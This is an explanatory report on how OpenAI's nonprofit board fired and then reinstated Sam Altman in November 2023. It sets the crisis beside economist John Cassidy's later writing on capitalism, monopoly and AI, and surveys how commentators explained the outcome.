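# John Cassidy and the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis

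## How OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and took him back

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive and co-founder. Over the next few days, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to any who did. Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats. The dispute raised the question of who controls a company and for whose benefit, a familiar subject for John Cassidy, who writes about economics for The New Yorker.

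### A charity at the top

In 2023 OpenAI was a hierarchy of legal entities with a charity, OpenAI, Inc., at the top. The charity was founded in December 2015. Its founding papers, which California's attorney general received as part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), rule out capital stock and permanently dedicate its property to charitable purposes. The charity's directors, known as the nonprofit board, controlled it, and nobody could buy control because it had no shares.

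Building AI systems is expensive, and in 2019 OpenAI added a subsidiary that could take investors' money. Investors in this capped-profit company could earn returns only up to a set limit. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* traces the chain of control downwards. The nonprofit owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, the employees and various investors, and owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company itself. Microsoft had a minority economic interest. (On the corporate map that Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, describes, Microsoft appears among the owners of the holding company instead. The nonprofit governs in both versions.)

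A backer of Microsoft's size would normally ask for a board seat and get one. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* explains that the nonprofit board had no need to give investors a say, because its duty was to the organisation's mission and not to profit. OpenAI defined that mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) benefits all of humanity. The independent directors held no equity. The venture capital firms had even less influence than Microsoft. Mathews reports that they had bought their shares from existing holders and had no board seats. She also found no sign in the investment documents of a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a crucial executive leaves.

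OpenAI's control by a nonprofit was public, and Microsoft had even promoted it. On 10 November, a week before the firing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked a conference in Paris whether people would rather get their technology from a nonprofit or from a company controlled by one man. He meant Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

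### Ten billion dollars or thirteen

Accounts of the crisis put Microsoft's investment at either $10 billion or $13 billion. The smaller figure is for one deal, announced in January 2023. Microsoft said only that the deal was worth billions. The figure of $10 billion, spread over several years, comes from a Bloomberg report cited by GeekWire. The larger figure adds investments of $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, which Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (2023) lists.

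Microsoft had committed $13 billion in total, but much less than that had reached OpenAI by the time of the firing. Microsoft later confirmed "total funding commitments of $13 billion" in its accounts for the quarter ending in September 2024, as GeekWire reported. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*, found that the money came in instalments and that a large part of it was computing time on Microsoft's servers instead of cash.

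Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it had not yet handed over most of the investment it had promised, and OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Albergotti writes that it could keep running the existing models if the partnership collapsed.

### Four votes out of six

Six people sat on the nonprofit board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three more directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in the year. Had they stayed, the board would have had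 nine members, and four votes would not have been a majority.

In most companies, shareholders can vote directors out. OpenAI, Inc. had no shareholders, and under the bylaws in OpenAI's 2017 filing, its directors were also its only "members", who elected and removed directors. The members could remove a director at any time, with or without cause, and could do so in writing without holding a meeting or warning the director. Written removal required as many signatures as the votes needed at a meeting with every member present, which was four on a board of six.

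Ordinary board business was harder to do quietly. A special meeting required 48 hours' notice, even if the notice was given by telephone or email, and a decision without a meeting required every director's written consent. These stricter rules applied to dismissing the chief executive, because he was an officer of the corporation as well as a director. But four directors, acting as members, could first remove Altman and Brockman from the board in writing. As the only remaining directors, they could then dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent.

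That is a reading of the 2017 text, and OpenAI did not explain the procedure when it announced the dismissal. The bylaws had also changed since 2017 in at least one respect: the filed version allows no more than seven directors. If the removal rules stayed the same, the three outside directors could not have acted alone against the three insiders and needed Sutskever's support.

### From Friday to Monday

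Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call at about noon on Friday, California time. Brockman got a separate call soon afterwards. By his account, in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023), the directors told him he was losing his board seat but was "vital to the company" and would keep his job.

In its public announcement, OpenAI (2023) attributed the decision to a "deliberative review process". The board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their work. The directors gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

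Microsoft learned of the firing one minute before the public did, a person familiar with the situation told Axios. GeekWire separately confirmed the short notice. Microsoft's first public statement was still mild, saying that it remained committed to Murati and her team (O'Brien, 2023). Brockman resigned within hours from the job the board had left him, and three senior researchers followed.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent the staff a memo about the firing, which Albergotti published in full. Lightcap ruled out "malfeasance" and any problem with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called the matter a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. However, he was not a director, and he wrote that the announcement had surprised the company's leaders too. Meanwhile investors, including Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia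 Capital, were working to get Altman reinstated.

Altman and Brockman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the board had chosen two days earlier, wanted them back. The directors refused, and that night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella responded before the stock market opened on Monday by hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group inside Microsoft. Microsoft also offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

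The employees' letter came out on Monday. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced it when it had almost 500 signatures. The usual figure for the final count is 745 of about 770 employees, though The Irish Times reported 747 by the end of the day. Both figures are about 97 per cent of the company.

The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for them all. Their conditions for staying were that every director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that Altman and Brockman return. They objected largely to the board's process and competence, writing that the company's leaders had repeatedly asked for specific facts but had never received any written evidence.

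The signatories also accused the directors of telling the leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This is the signatories' account of a private conversation, but if a director did make the remark, it fits the board's legal position better than it may seem to. The directors' duty was to the charity's purpose, as OpenAI had repeated in Friday's announcement, and that duty did not require them to keep the subsidiary alive in all circumstances.

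Sutskever was one of the signatories, which meant he was demanding his own resignation. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he posted that morning, and he promised to do all he could to reunite the company. His change of heart could not reverse the decision by itself, because Altman and Brockman no longer had votes and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held three of the remaining four.

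Those three held out through Monday while the pressure on them grew. Investors looked into legal action. Some of OpenAI's customers approached rival developers such as Anthropic and Cohere, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce publicly offered to match the salaries of OpenAI's researchers. Nadella said he would back Altman whether he worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft. He also wanted changes in how OpenAI governed itself. "Surprises are bad," he said in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted. Shear, whom the board had appointed, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a summary of the affair from the online education company DeepLearning.AI.

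### What the employees had to lose

OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. The company's shares did not trade on any exchange, so employees could sell theirs only when the company arranged a sale. When the board fired Altman, OpenAI had almost completed a tender offer, a sale in which a new investor offers to buy shares from employees and early backers. Thrive Capital was leading it at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Fortune's *A breakdown of the OpenAI "boardroom coup" that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (2023) gives the beginning of December as its closing date, about two weeks after the firing.

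The buyers planned to take up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. Split equally among current employees, $1 billion would have come to about $1.3 million each, but former employees and other investors could sell too, and some people owned far more than others. Employees held "profit participation units", which were claims on a share of the company's profits. In *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that key staff's units would have been worth more than $10 million. That estimate covers their whole holdings, so it doesn't show how much they could have sold in December.

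The sale's prospects rose and fell with Altman's. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected the deal to collapse or go ahead at a lower price. That night, as staff worked to bring Altman back, the sale looked safe again. After he went to Microsoft, SemiAnalysis considered the sale lost, though it expected Microsoft to treat any employees who joined him very well. After Altman was reinstated, The Information reported that the sale was back on track at the original $86 billion valuation.

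The signatories did not mention the tender offer in their letter, and the number of signatures does not show whether they acted out of loyalty to Altman or worry about money. For anyone who hoped to sell shares in December, both were reasons to sign. Microsoft's job offer also made the threat to resign less risky, since nobody who signed had to expect time out of work.

### The new board

The board relented late on Tuesday. Early on Wednesday 22 November, Eastern time, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return under a new initial board, as Fortune (2023) reported. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair it. The other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only previous director to stay.

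The employees got only part of what they had asked for. They had proposed Taylor and Hurd as directors, but only Taylor joined the board, and D'Angelo stayed on although they had wanted the whole board to resign. The directors who had removed Altman did lose their majority. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but not to the board, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

OpenAI completed the arrangements on Wednesday 29 November. Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) reports that a Microsoft representative could now observe the board but not vote. Altman and Taylor welcomed the observer in their messages to staff that day. Altman also thanked Nadella and his colleagues for their support, and wrote that OpenAI had not lost any employees. Murati went back to being chief technology officer. Sutskever was no longer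 on the board, and Altman wrote only that they were discussing how Sutskever might continue to work at the company.

The charity stayed at the top of the structure and kept its powers over the business. Taylor promised a larger board and an independent committee to oversee a review of what had happened. The directors had still not publicly given an example of the lack of candour for which they had dismissed Altman.

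## What can be established about Cassidy's view

Cassidy has been a staff writer at The New Yorker since 1995 and writes its economics column, The Financial Page. If he commented on the OpenAI crisis in print, he most likely did so there. He may well have written such a column, but neither the magazine's archive nor a reliable description of one was available. Without the text, there is no sound basis for saying what he thought of the firing, the board or Microsoft's role.

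Cassidy's listed radio appearances also give no evidence of his view. He is an occasional guest on WNYC, New York's public radio station, but its list of his appearances, *John Cassidy*, has no entries between 18 January 2023, when he discussed the federal debt ceiling, and 12 April 2024, when he discussed inflation. *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), a Columbia Journalism Review newsletter that looked back at the crisis and drew on reporting from Reuters, The New York Times and The Atlantic, does not mention him either. His absence from a single newsletter is only weak evidence that he wrote nothing about the crisis.

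Alternative Radio's *AI & the Crisis of Capitalism* is the sales page for a talk by Cassidy, which Alternative Radio's *John Cassidy* dates to 10 April 2026. The blurb quotes Sam Altman's prediction that AI will lead to cures for diseases "at an unprecedented rate". Because the blurb is the distributor's publicity, it doesn't show that Cassidy mentioned Altman.

Cassidy discussed AI companies and his three books at length in interviews from 2025 and 2026, at least eighteen months after the firing. These interviews show how he thinks about concentrated ownership and who pays when an industry gets into trouble. The comparisons with OpenAI below are inferences from his work, and he did not make them in these interviews.

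### From internet idealism to monopoly

Cassidy's *Dot.con* (2002) is a history of the late-1990s internet stock bubble, which he had covered as a reporter. In *How the Right and the Left Converged Against Capitalism*, an interview with The UnPopulist that seems to date from early 2026, he recalled that the people around Wired magazine and the technology enthusiasts of San Francisco had expected the internet to break down existing authority and spread power more evenly. He said many liberals and leftists had shared that hope.

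Cassidy calls the online economy "innately monopolistic" because once a company has built an online service, serving another customer costs almost nothing. This gives the biggest companies an advantage that smaller ones struggle to overcome. He also thinks the internet giants have lately used their money to buy political power.

This is hindsight, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to the book. Cassidy told The UnPopulist that he never heard anybody in the 1990s predict such an outcome, and that he would have quoted a book that predicted it.

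OpenAI fits only loosely into Cassidy's story of idealists who lose out to the economics of their own technology. Like them, it started from an ideal and later took investors' money. But his explanation depends on extra customers costing almost nothing to serve, whereas OpenAI needed Microsoft's data centres to run its models as well as to train them. High costs can also leave a market to a few large firms, though not through the mechanism he describes.

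### Private profits and public losses

*How Markets Fail* (2009) combines a sceptical history of economics with an account of the American housing bubble and the credit crash that followed. Cassidy returned to its subject in EconoFact's *Capitalism Through the Centuries* (2026), when an audience member asked whether capitalism lets private owners keep the gains while the public absorbs the losses.

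He did not see this as a big problem for most goods. A company that makes bad golf clubs will probably go out of business when a rival makes better ones, which is the standard defence of the system. Finance has worked differently. Banks and other institutions made very large profits while they inflated the market in subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. When the bubble burst, the government rescued banks with taxpayers' money, and the Federal Reserve supported private credit for years. Cassidy considers the Fed's support just as important as the bailouts, although fewer people noticed it.

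Cassidy told The UnPopulist that the bank bailout was politically horrible but economically necessary, because the United States had tried letting banks fail in the early 1930s and got three years of bank collapses. He seems more troubled by how quickly the rescue worked. The worst of the crisis lasted about six months, and by early 2010 Congress had no appetite for the more radical banking reforms.

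Cassidy takes from this history the general lesson that unregulated financial markets are dangerous, but he warns against applying it mechanically. Someone who learned in 2008 that trouble starts in the credit markets may now watch private lending funds and overlook stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Stablecoin issuers hold US government bonds as backing, so a run on a large stablecoin could spread to the bond market.

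Who bears the losses matters for OpenAI too. Its mission of benefiting all of humanity implies concern for people who own no part of the company but could be harmed by its technology. Economists call such harms externalities, and Cassidy counts them among the oldest complaints against industrial capitalism, with climate change as the best-known modern case. OpenAI tried to deal with them through its own profit cap and nonprofit board, whereas the financial regulation Cassidy supports is imposed from outside the firm. Nothing in his account of the banks shows whether he would have trusted a company's own directors to do a regulator's job.

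### Why capitalism keeps surviving

Cassidy's most recent book, *Capitalism and Its Critics* (2025), is subtitled *A History: From the Industrial Revolution to AI*. He got the idea in 2016, when Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump were running for president as critics of the economic system from the left and the right. He told Surowiecki in *John Cassidy*, an interview for The Yale Review, that he feared writing yet another history of neoliberalism and kept moving his starting point back. He ended up at about 1770, when the first mechanised cotton factory opened in Derbyshire and the East India Company needed a bailout.

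The book tells the story of capitalism through 28 of its critics, whose complaints change less than the system does. Cassidy listed four of these complaints for EconoFact: capitalism exploits people, is unstable without government help, ruins nature and tends towards monopoly.

Monopoly is the complaint closest to the question of who controls AI. The first critic in the book is William Bolts, a whistleblower from the East India Company, which held a royal monopoly on trade between England and most of Asia. In *What's Next for Capitalism*, Parramore's interview for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Cassidy explains that the company profited twice, because it could use its power as a buyer to underpay producers in India and then sell in Britain as the only importer. The book also includes Adam Smith as a critic because he defended competition and detested such monopolies. Cassidy believes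 that monopoly capitalism has returned, most strikingly in the technology industry.

Critics have been predicting the end of capitalism for almost as long as it has existed. Marx and Engels hoped the financial crisis of 1857 would be the last one. They had some reason to expect workers to grow poorer, because wages lagged behind productivity for roughly the first fifty years of Britain's Industrial Revolution, a period economic historians call "Engels' Pause". Wages rose later, as demand for labour grew and workers formed unions. Governments passed factory laws and, in Bismarck's Germany, introduced social insurance to win workers away from the socialists. Cassidy therefore attributes capitalism's survival largely to governments, which have reshaped it under political pressure, usually in a crisis.

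He borrows part of this explanation from Karl Polanyi, an economic thinker who fled fascism in the 1930s. Polanyi described a "double movement". First, governments try to create a free market with little regulation. This disrupts so many lives that people then turn to politics for protection, which may bring a welfare state or a dictatorship. In EconoFact's *Capitalism and Its Critics* (2025), Cassidy applied the idea to the present, treating global free trade after the Cold War as the first movement and today's populism as the second.

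Cassidy wants to reform capitalism, not abolish it. He told Parramore that he sometimes calls himself an "old Keynesian", meaning that he favours full employment, a strong safety net and a regulated financial sector. He has also come to appreciate economists such as Michał Kalecki, who argued that business owners would eventually oppose full employment because it weakened their control of the workplace.

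### Who would own the machines

Cassidy's history connects AI to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Cassidy grew up in Leeds, in the part of England they came from, and even there "Luddite" was an insult. His chapter on them is titled "The Logic of the Luddites". They were skilled artisans with old legal protections, including compulsory apprenticeships and bans on some imports. When factory owners brought in machines that did the same work more cheaply, the artisans petitioned Parliament to enforce the law. They turned to violence only after Parliament ignored them. Cassidy suggests that many middle-class professionals may become Luddites too if the worst forecasts about AI and jobs prove correct.

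Cassidy says that five years ago most economists expected AI to complement workers, making them more productive and so, in time, better paid. But while working on a piece for The New Yorker in 2025, he found that some prominent economists were worried AI would substitute for workers instead.

He returned to the theme in a column on 12 January 2026. According to Writing, Rhetoric, and AI's *The Dangerous Paradox of A.I. Abundance* (2026), a short summary of the column for a course at Eastern Michigan University, he used economic theory and current forecasts to show how AI could concentrate income in corporations while reducing jobs and wages. The summary mentions neither OpenAI nor Altman.

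Cassidy gave a fuller version of the argument to The UnPopulist. If AI can do office work more cheaply than people, companies will have a profit motive to replace many of them. The money that used to go to wages will then go to the owners of the technology, and inequality will grow. Some AI executives accept this, and Cassidy named Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who by Cassidy's account expects half of white-collar occupations to disappear and thinks governments will have to tax capital much more heavily.

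The owners also have a problem, because people without wages can't buy what the machines produce. The British writer John Hobson worried about a shortage of consumers in the late nineteenth century. After the Second World War, American carmakers dealt with it by sharing their productivity gains with workers, while the unions left investment decisions to management. Cassidy does not know what the equivalent bargain would be in an economy that hardly needs workers.

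Cassidy expects voters to force the government to act as long as democracy lasts. By his rough figures, labour's share of GDP has fallen from about 65 per cent to below 50 per cent in twenty years, and he told EconoFact that the political system would not accept a fall to 40 or 30. It could respond with a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or a public investment fund like Norway's that would give citizens a share of the profits. He is less sure that such a fall will come. He called himself "sort of agnostic" about the size of the AI shock. He expects significant job losses but doubts the most extreme predictions.

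Cassidy outlined to Surowiecki one possible future, "monopoly tech capitalism", in which a few firms keep their power and a basic income makes the arrangement more acceptable to everyone else. He told Parramore that he himself favours vigorous antitrust enforcement and perhaps a global wealth tax, which he thinks could become essential if AI shifts much more income from labour to capital.

In the same conversation, Cassidy made the remark that comes closest to the dispute at OpenAI. If machines become truly smarter than people, he said, "and they’re controlled by profit-seeking corporations", that would be "a world-shattering development". He was talking about surveillance at work and the effect of technology on people's humanity, not Altman's return. He did not discuss what a company's legal form could do about such a development, although the crisis largely tested how far the charity could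 control OpenAI.

His history does not suggest an obvious verdict on the crisis either. In it, organised workers are among the main checks on the owners of capital, but OpenAI's employees organised on the same side as the investors. A reader of Cassidy could call the employees' letter successful collective bargaining, or a victory for capital that the workers helped to win.

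## How commentators explained the crisis at the time

Several commentators decided within days that financial interests had won at OpenAI. Others thought the directors had fired Altman because they no longer believed him, and some blamed the company's structure or the way the board had handled the firing. Some wrote while Altman seemed to be on his way to Microsoft and others after he had returned as chief executive, so they were not all explaining the same events.

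### Capital against the mission

Katharina Pistor, a professor of comparative law at Columbia, thought the outcome was predictable. Her column *In AI, capital wins again*, reprinted in The Jordan Times, argued that capital usually wins when people disagree about the future of an innovative product. OpenAI had hoped to live on donations but raised only $130 million in three years against a goal of $1 billion. It then turned to private investors and tried to protect its mission by denying them formal control. Pistor thought Microsoft could accept those terms because it cared less about dividends than about OpenAI's products and the people who made them. After the firing, Microsoft threatened OpenAI's finances just by offering those people jobs.

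Pistor compared this with two other broken promises. Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, predicted a "tectonic shift" towards sustainable investing in 2022, but the firm soon downgraded climate change to one risk factor among others. Her second example was private banks, which create most of the money in circulation and rely on governments to rescue them in a crisis. Yet few governments have tried to take back control, because they fear that capital will leave. Pistor concluded that if states can't restrain capital, a small nonprofit "never stood a chance".

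BlackRock was always a profit-making company, so its retreat is weak evidence about what a charity can withstand. Pistor's account of Microsoft's job offer is more persuasive because it explains how an investor without a vote could still pressure the board.

In *What's the real Frankenstein monster of AI?*, Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, imagined designing a company to capture the benefits of AI without the dangers. He ended up with roughly OpenAI's structure, and thought its one flaw was that the people inside could still want to get rich, which no design could prevent. Even employees who worried about safety owned stakes that would be worth more if the company put growth first, and they hoped to sell some of them in the coming tender offer.

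That argument explains the staff's behavior better than the directors'. The three independent directors held no equity, and they all resisted Altman's return for days.

Scientific American's opinion essay *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* was angrier. The essayist wrote that "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" had stripped a nonprofit of its power because they disliked its personnel decisions, and that Microsoft had leverage over OpenAI because it had yet to pay out most of its promised investment. "Conspiracy" is a poor description of a campaign in which nearly the whole staff signed a letter. The essayist admitted that nobody outside knew exactly why the board had fired Altman, but the complaint about how he came back doesn't depend on the reason he was fired.

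### A chief executive the directors could not believe

The board had said that Altman's lack of candour hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities. The journalist Eric Newcomer took this seriously during the negotiations over Altman's return. His *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* reported, from unnamed sources, that some directors felt unable to oversee the company because they couldn't believe what Altman told them.

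Newcomer thought this mattered more at OpenAI than at an ordinary start-up, because Altman had cited the nonprofit board as a reason to trust the company. He had told Congress that a nonprofit governed OpenAI, and that summer he had told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Mollman (2023) recalled this remark during the crisis in *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman*. If the directors couldn't rely on what Altman told them, their oversight offered the public little protection.

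Newcomer doubted that the board had a single decisive offence in mind. He pointed instead to earlier splits. A source had told him that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm Altman once ran, had asked Altman to leave. A group of OpenAI researchers had left to found Anthropic, and Elon Musk, another co-founder of OpenAI, had also fallen out with Altman. This history makes the directors' complaint more plausible, but it doesn't show that Altman misled them. Newcomer thought the directors had "bungled" their public explanation and needed to give a better one.

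Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, supported the trust explanation from inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reproduced the post in which he said he had checked the board's reasons before accepting the job. He wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

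Shear had publicly favoured slowing work on advanced AI, so he had no obvious reason to find a safety motive embarrassing, but he did have customers and employees to reassure. He soon threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence, so what they told him on Sunday can't have satisfied him for long.

Helen Toner gave much the same account when she resigned from the board, writing that the decision concerned the board's "ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work (Toner, 2023). *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) summarised a later interview with The Wall Street Journal, in which Toner again blamed a lack of trust without giving details.

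### A board without leverage

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, agreed that the directors were within their rights. In *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, he quoted the capped-profit company's operating agreement, which put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, so it was the directors' job to fire Altman if they believed he was not serving that mission.

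Thompson argued that OpenAI, a charity set up to develop AI safely, was weak because it had no capital of its own. It needed enormous computing power but had ruled out a conventional venture capital deal. It therefore gave Microsoft a perpetual licence to its technology, up to the point of artificial general intelligence, in exchange for computing credits. Once Altman agreed to join Microsoft, Microsoft had the technology and could expect to get many of the researchers too. Thompson wrote that one could say Microsoft had just acquired OpenAI "for $0".

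Thompson concluded that companies should be organised only as for-profit corporations, because self-interest aligns people more reliably than a written mission does. But he was wary of how neatly the affair confirmed what he already believed, and he acknowledged that the board might have had good cause to fire Altman.

His argument explains why OpenAI was an unstable business partner, but it is less convincing as a plan for protecting its mission. A for-profit OpenAI might have had enough capital to stand up to Microsoft, but its directors would have answered to shareholders, who had little reason to want Altman removed.

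*Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, argued that OpenAI's need for money also constrained the board. OpenAI had told investors to think of their money as something like a donation, so on paper Microsoft had no claim on how OpenAI spent it. But OpenAI always needed another round of funding because it kept hiring and training larger models. The directors couldn't turn it back into a research laboratory. Without commercial products, it could not pay hundreds of leading researchers or spend billions of dollars on training. If those researchers left, power over AI would move to Microsoft and Google, which might care even less about safety.

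### Whether safety caused the firing

Pistor and Reich both assumed that the directors were defending OpenAI's mission against Altman's commercial ambitions. Neither had direct evidence, and both hedged accordingly, Pistor with "apparently" and Reich with "presumably". Understanding AI also assumed a safety motive, partly because of press reports that Altman's commercial timetable had made the board uncomfortable.

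The newsletter's other evidence was the directors' connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and effort available, and some of whose members prioritize the risks from AI. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, which had also paid $55 million to create her research centre at Georgetown. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of a charity that incubates effective altruist projects. Robison also quoted the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, who went further and blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. These ties indicate what Toner and McCauley probably cared about, but don't explain why four directors voted as they did. The newsletter mentions no such ties for the other two, Sutskever and D'Angelo.

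Sutskever's remarks to staff were better evidence of a safety motive. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, he said the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AI "that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took this as a sign that the board thought the company was moving too fast. But benefiting humanity is also the charity's official purpose, which a director could invoke in almost any dispute.

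Shear had denied a "specific" disagreement on safety, which does not rule out a more general unease. A quarrel that CJR described shows how hard it is to separate concern about safety from distrust of Altman. Altman reportedly objected that an academic paper by Toner was too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic, then allegedly tried to get her off the board. The paper was about AI risk, but an attempt to remove her would also have given the directors a reason to distrust him.

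The evidence available in November 2023 favored the trust explanation. Shear and Toner had both supported it, while the case for a dispute over a particular product or the speed of development was mostly inference. Concern about safety may still have made the directors less willing to tolerate a chief executive they didn't believe. Newcomer pointed out that a breakdown in trust is more dangerous if the company might build something catastrophic.

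### Who brought Altman back

Writers who disagreed about Altman's firing mostly agreed about his return, accepting that Microsoft's money and computing power had left the board in a weak position. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, whom Mollman quoted, called OpenAI's structure "basically a time bomb" because OpenAI relied on one company for most of its cash and computing power, which had in effect given that company control.

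In *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, the writer Max Read compared OpenAI to other nonprofits, whose biggest donors often set the priorities regardless of the legal documents. OpenAI's main "donor", he explained, was Microsoft, which sold software for profit and expected a return. But he didn't think Microsoft had simply been giving the orders. It had to pay attention to the board's wishes too, because it had bet heavily on a company it didn't control.

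Pistor expected Microsoft to be "the one ultimately calling the shots" from then on, because Altman owed it his job. That explanation leaves out the employees' role. Microsoft's job offer was powerful because so many of them were prepared to accept it, and Understanding AI considered the board's basic problem to be that it lacked their support. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of legal developments in the Harvard Law Review, credits Altman's reinstatement to both Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force".

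The trust and capital explanations can both be right. The directors may have fired Altman because they didn't believe him, while investors, Microsoft and the staff brought him back because they expected to lose too much without him. Altman's supporters could back him without knowing why the board had acted, and the employees complained that nobody would tell them. On the Sunday of the crisis, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus came close to combining the two explanations in a post that Mollman reported. He thought it ominous that people with a financial interest could overpower the board so easily, whatever its reasons.

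Combining the two means giving up part of Pistor's and Reich's account. If the board fired Altman because it didn't trust him, capital overrode a charity's right to choose its own chief executive, but not necessarily a decision to make AI safer.

### Whether a better-prepared board could have won

*OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) collected governance specialists' criticisms of the board's preparation. They said the board was small and inexperienced, and that it had kept its own chairman out of the decision and had not told the investors. They also criticised the board for making the announcement on a Friday afternoon, which left no time for conversations that might have reassured employees. Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, said the directors might have made the right decision but undermined it by carrying it out poorly. An article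 from the business school IMD similarly argued that the directors had acted clumsily, but that this did not make them wrong.

Some of these mistakes would have been easy to avoid, but others were harder. Brockman, the chairman, was Altman's close ally, and telling him or Microsoft before the vote would have risked alerting Altman.

Casey Newton, the editor of Platformer, doubted that any amount of preparation would have enabled the board to defeat Altman. "The board was never going to win a fight with him," he wrote, even if it had explained itself well. ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought for the company's employees, and Altman was popular both inside OpenAI and with politicians. Thompson's argument supports this view, since a better announcement would not have given the directors any capital.

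Newton probably overstated the case. The employees and Shear were both asking for evidence, and a documented explanation might have kept some of them, perhaps even Sutskever, on the board's side. It could at least have given the board more time. But the employees would still have had an interest in the share sale, Microsoft could still have hired them, and a board that survived the week would still have needed Microsoft's computers.

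### What followed for governing AI companies

Commentators who thought capital had won generally looked to government. Reich argued that private companies could not police themselves, but he wondered whether politicians would do better, since they are also susceptible to big money. Pistor's history is even less encouraging, because in it states lose to capital too. But public rules, unlike OpenAI's structure, could bind Microsoft as well as OpenAI, so researchers could not escape them by changing employers within the same country.

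Roberto Tallarita, a scholar of corporate governance, developed this argument in the Harvard Business Review that December. Matteo Gatti explains its main steps in a review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. However tightly a company restricts itself, a rival without those restrictions can hire its people and use their knowledge. Writing stricter rules into the company's contracts doesn't solve the problem, because investors would then prefer a competitor that left more room for profit. A board's power to take control in an emergency also doesn't help much if the AI itself has become uncontrollable. Tallarita therefore wanted legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. He thought better corporate governance could help during a transition but "cannot be a long-term substitute" for public control of catastrophic risks (quoted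 in Board Agenda, 2023).

If the problem was trust, the board needed reliable information that didn't come through Altman and enough staff support to keep a dismissal from being reversed. More legal power would not have helped much, because the directors could already fire the chief executive. Shear had planned to hire an independent investigator within 30 days and to push for major governance changes if the findings justified them. Tallarita also wanted AI companies to appoint directors with more varied viewpoints and to reward them for spending time on the job. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reported that Toner and McCauley argued in May 2024 that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not serve the public good without regulation.

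Thompson's argument implies a return to ordinary corporate control, in which directors answer to investors. The idea still has supporters. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who criticise arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic that let unelected directors override investors in pursuit of a social mission.

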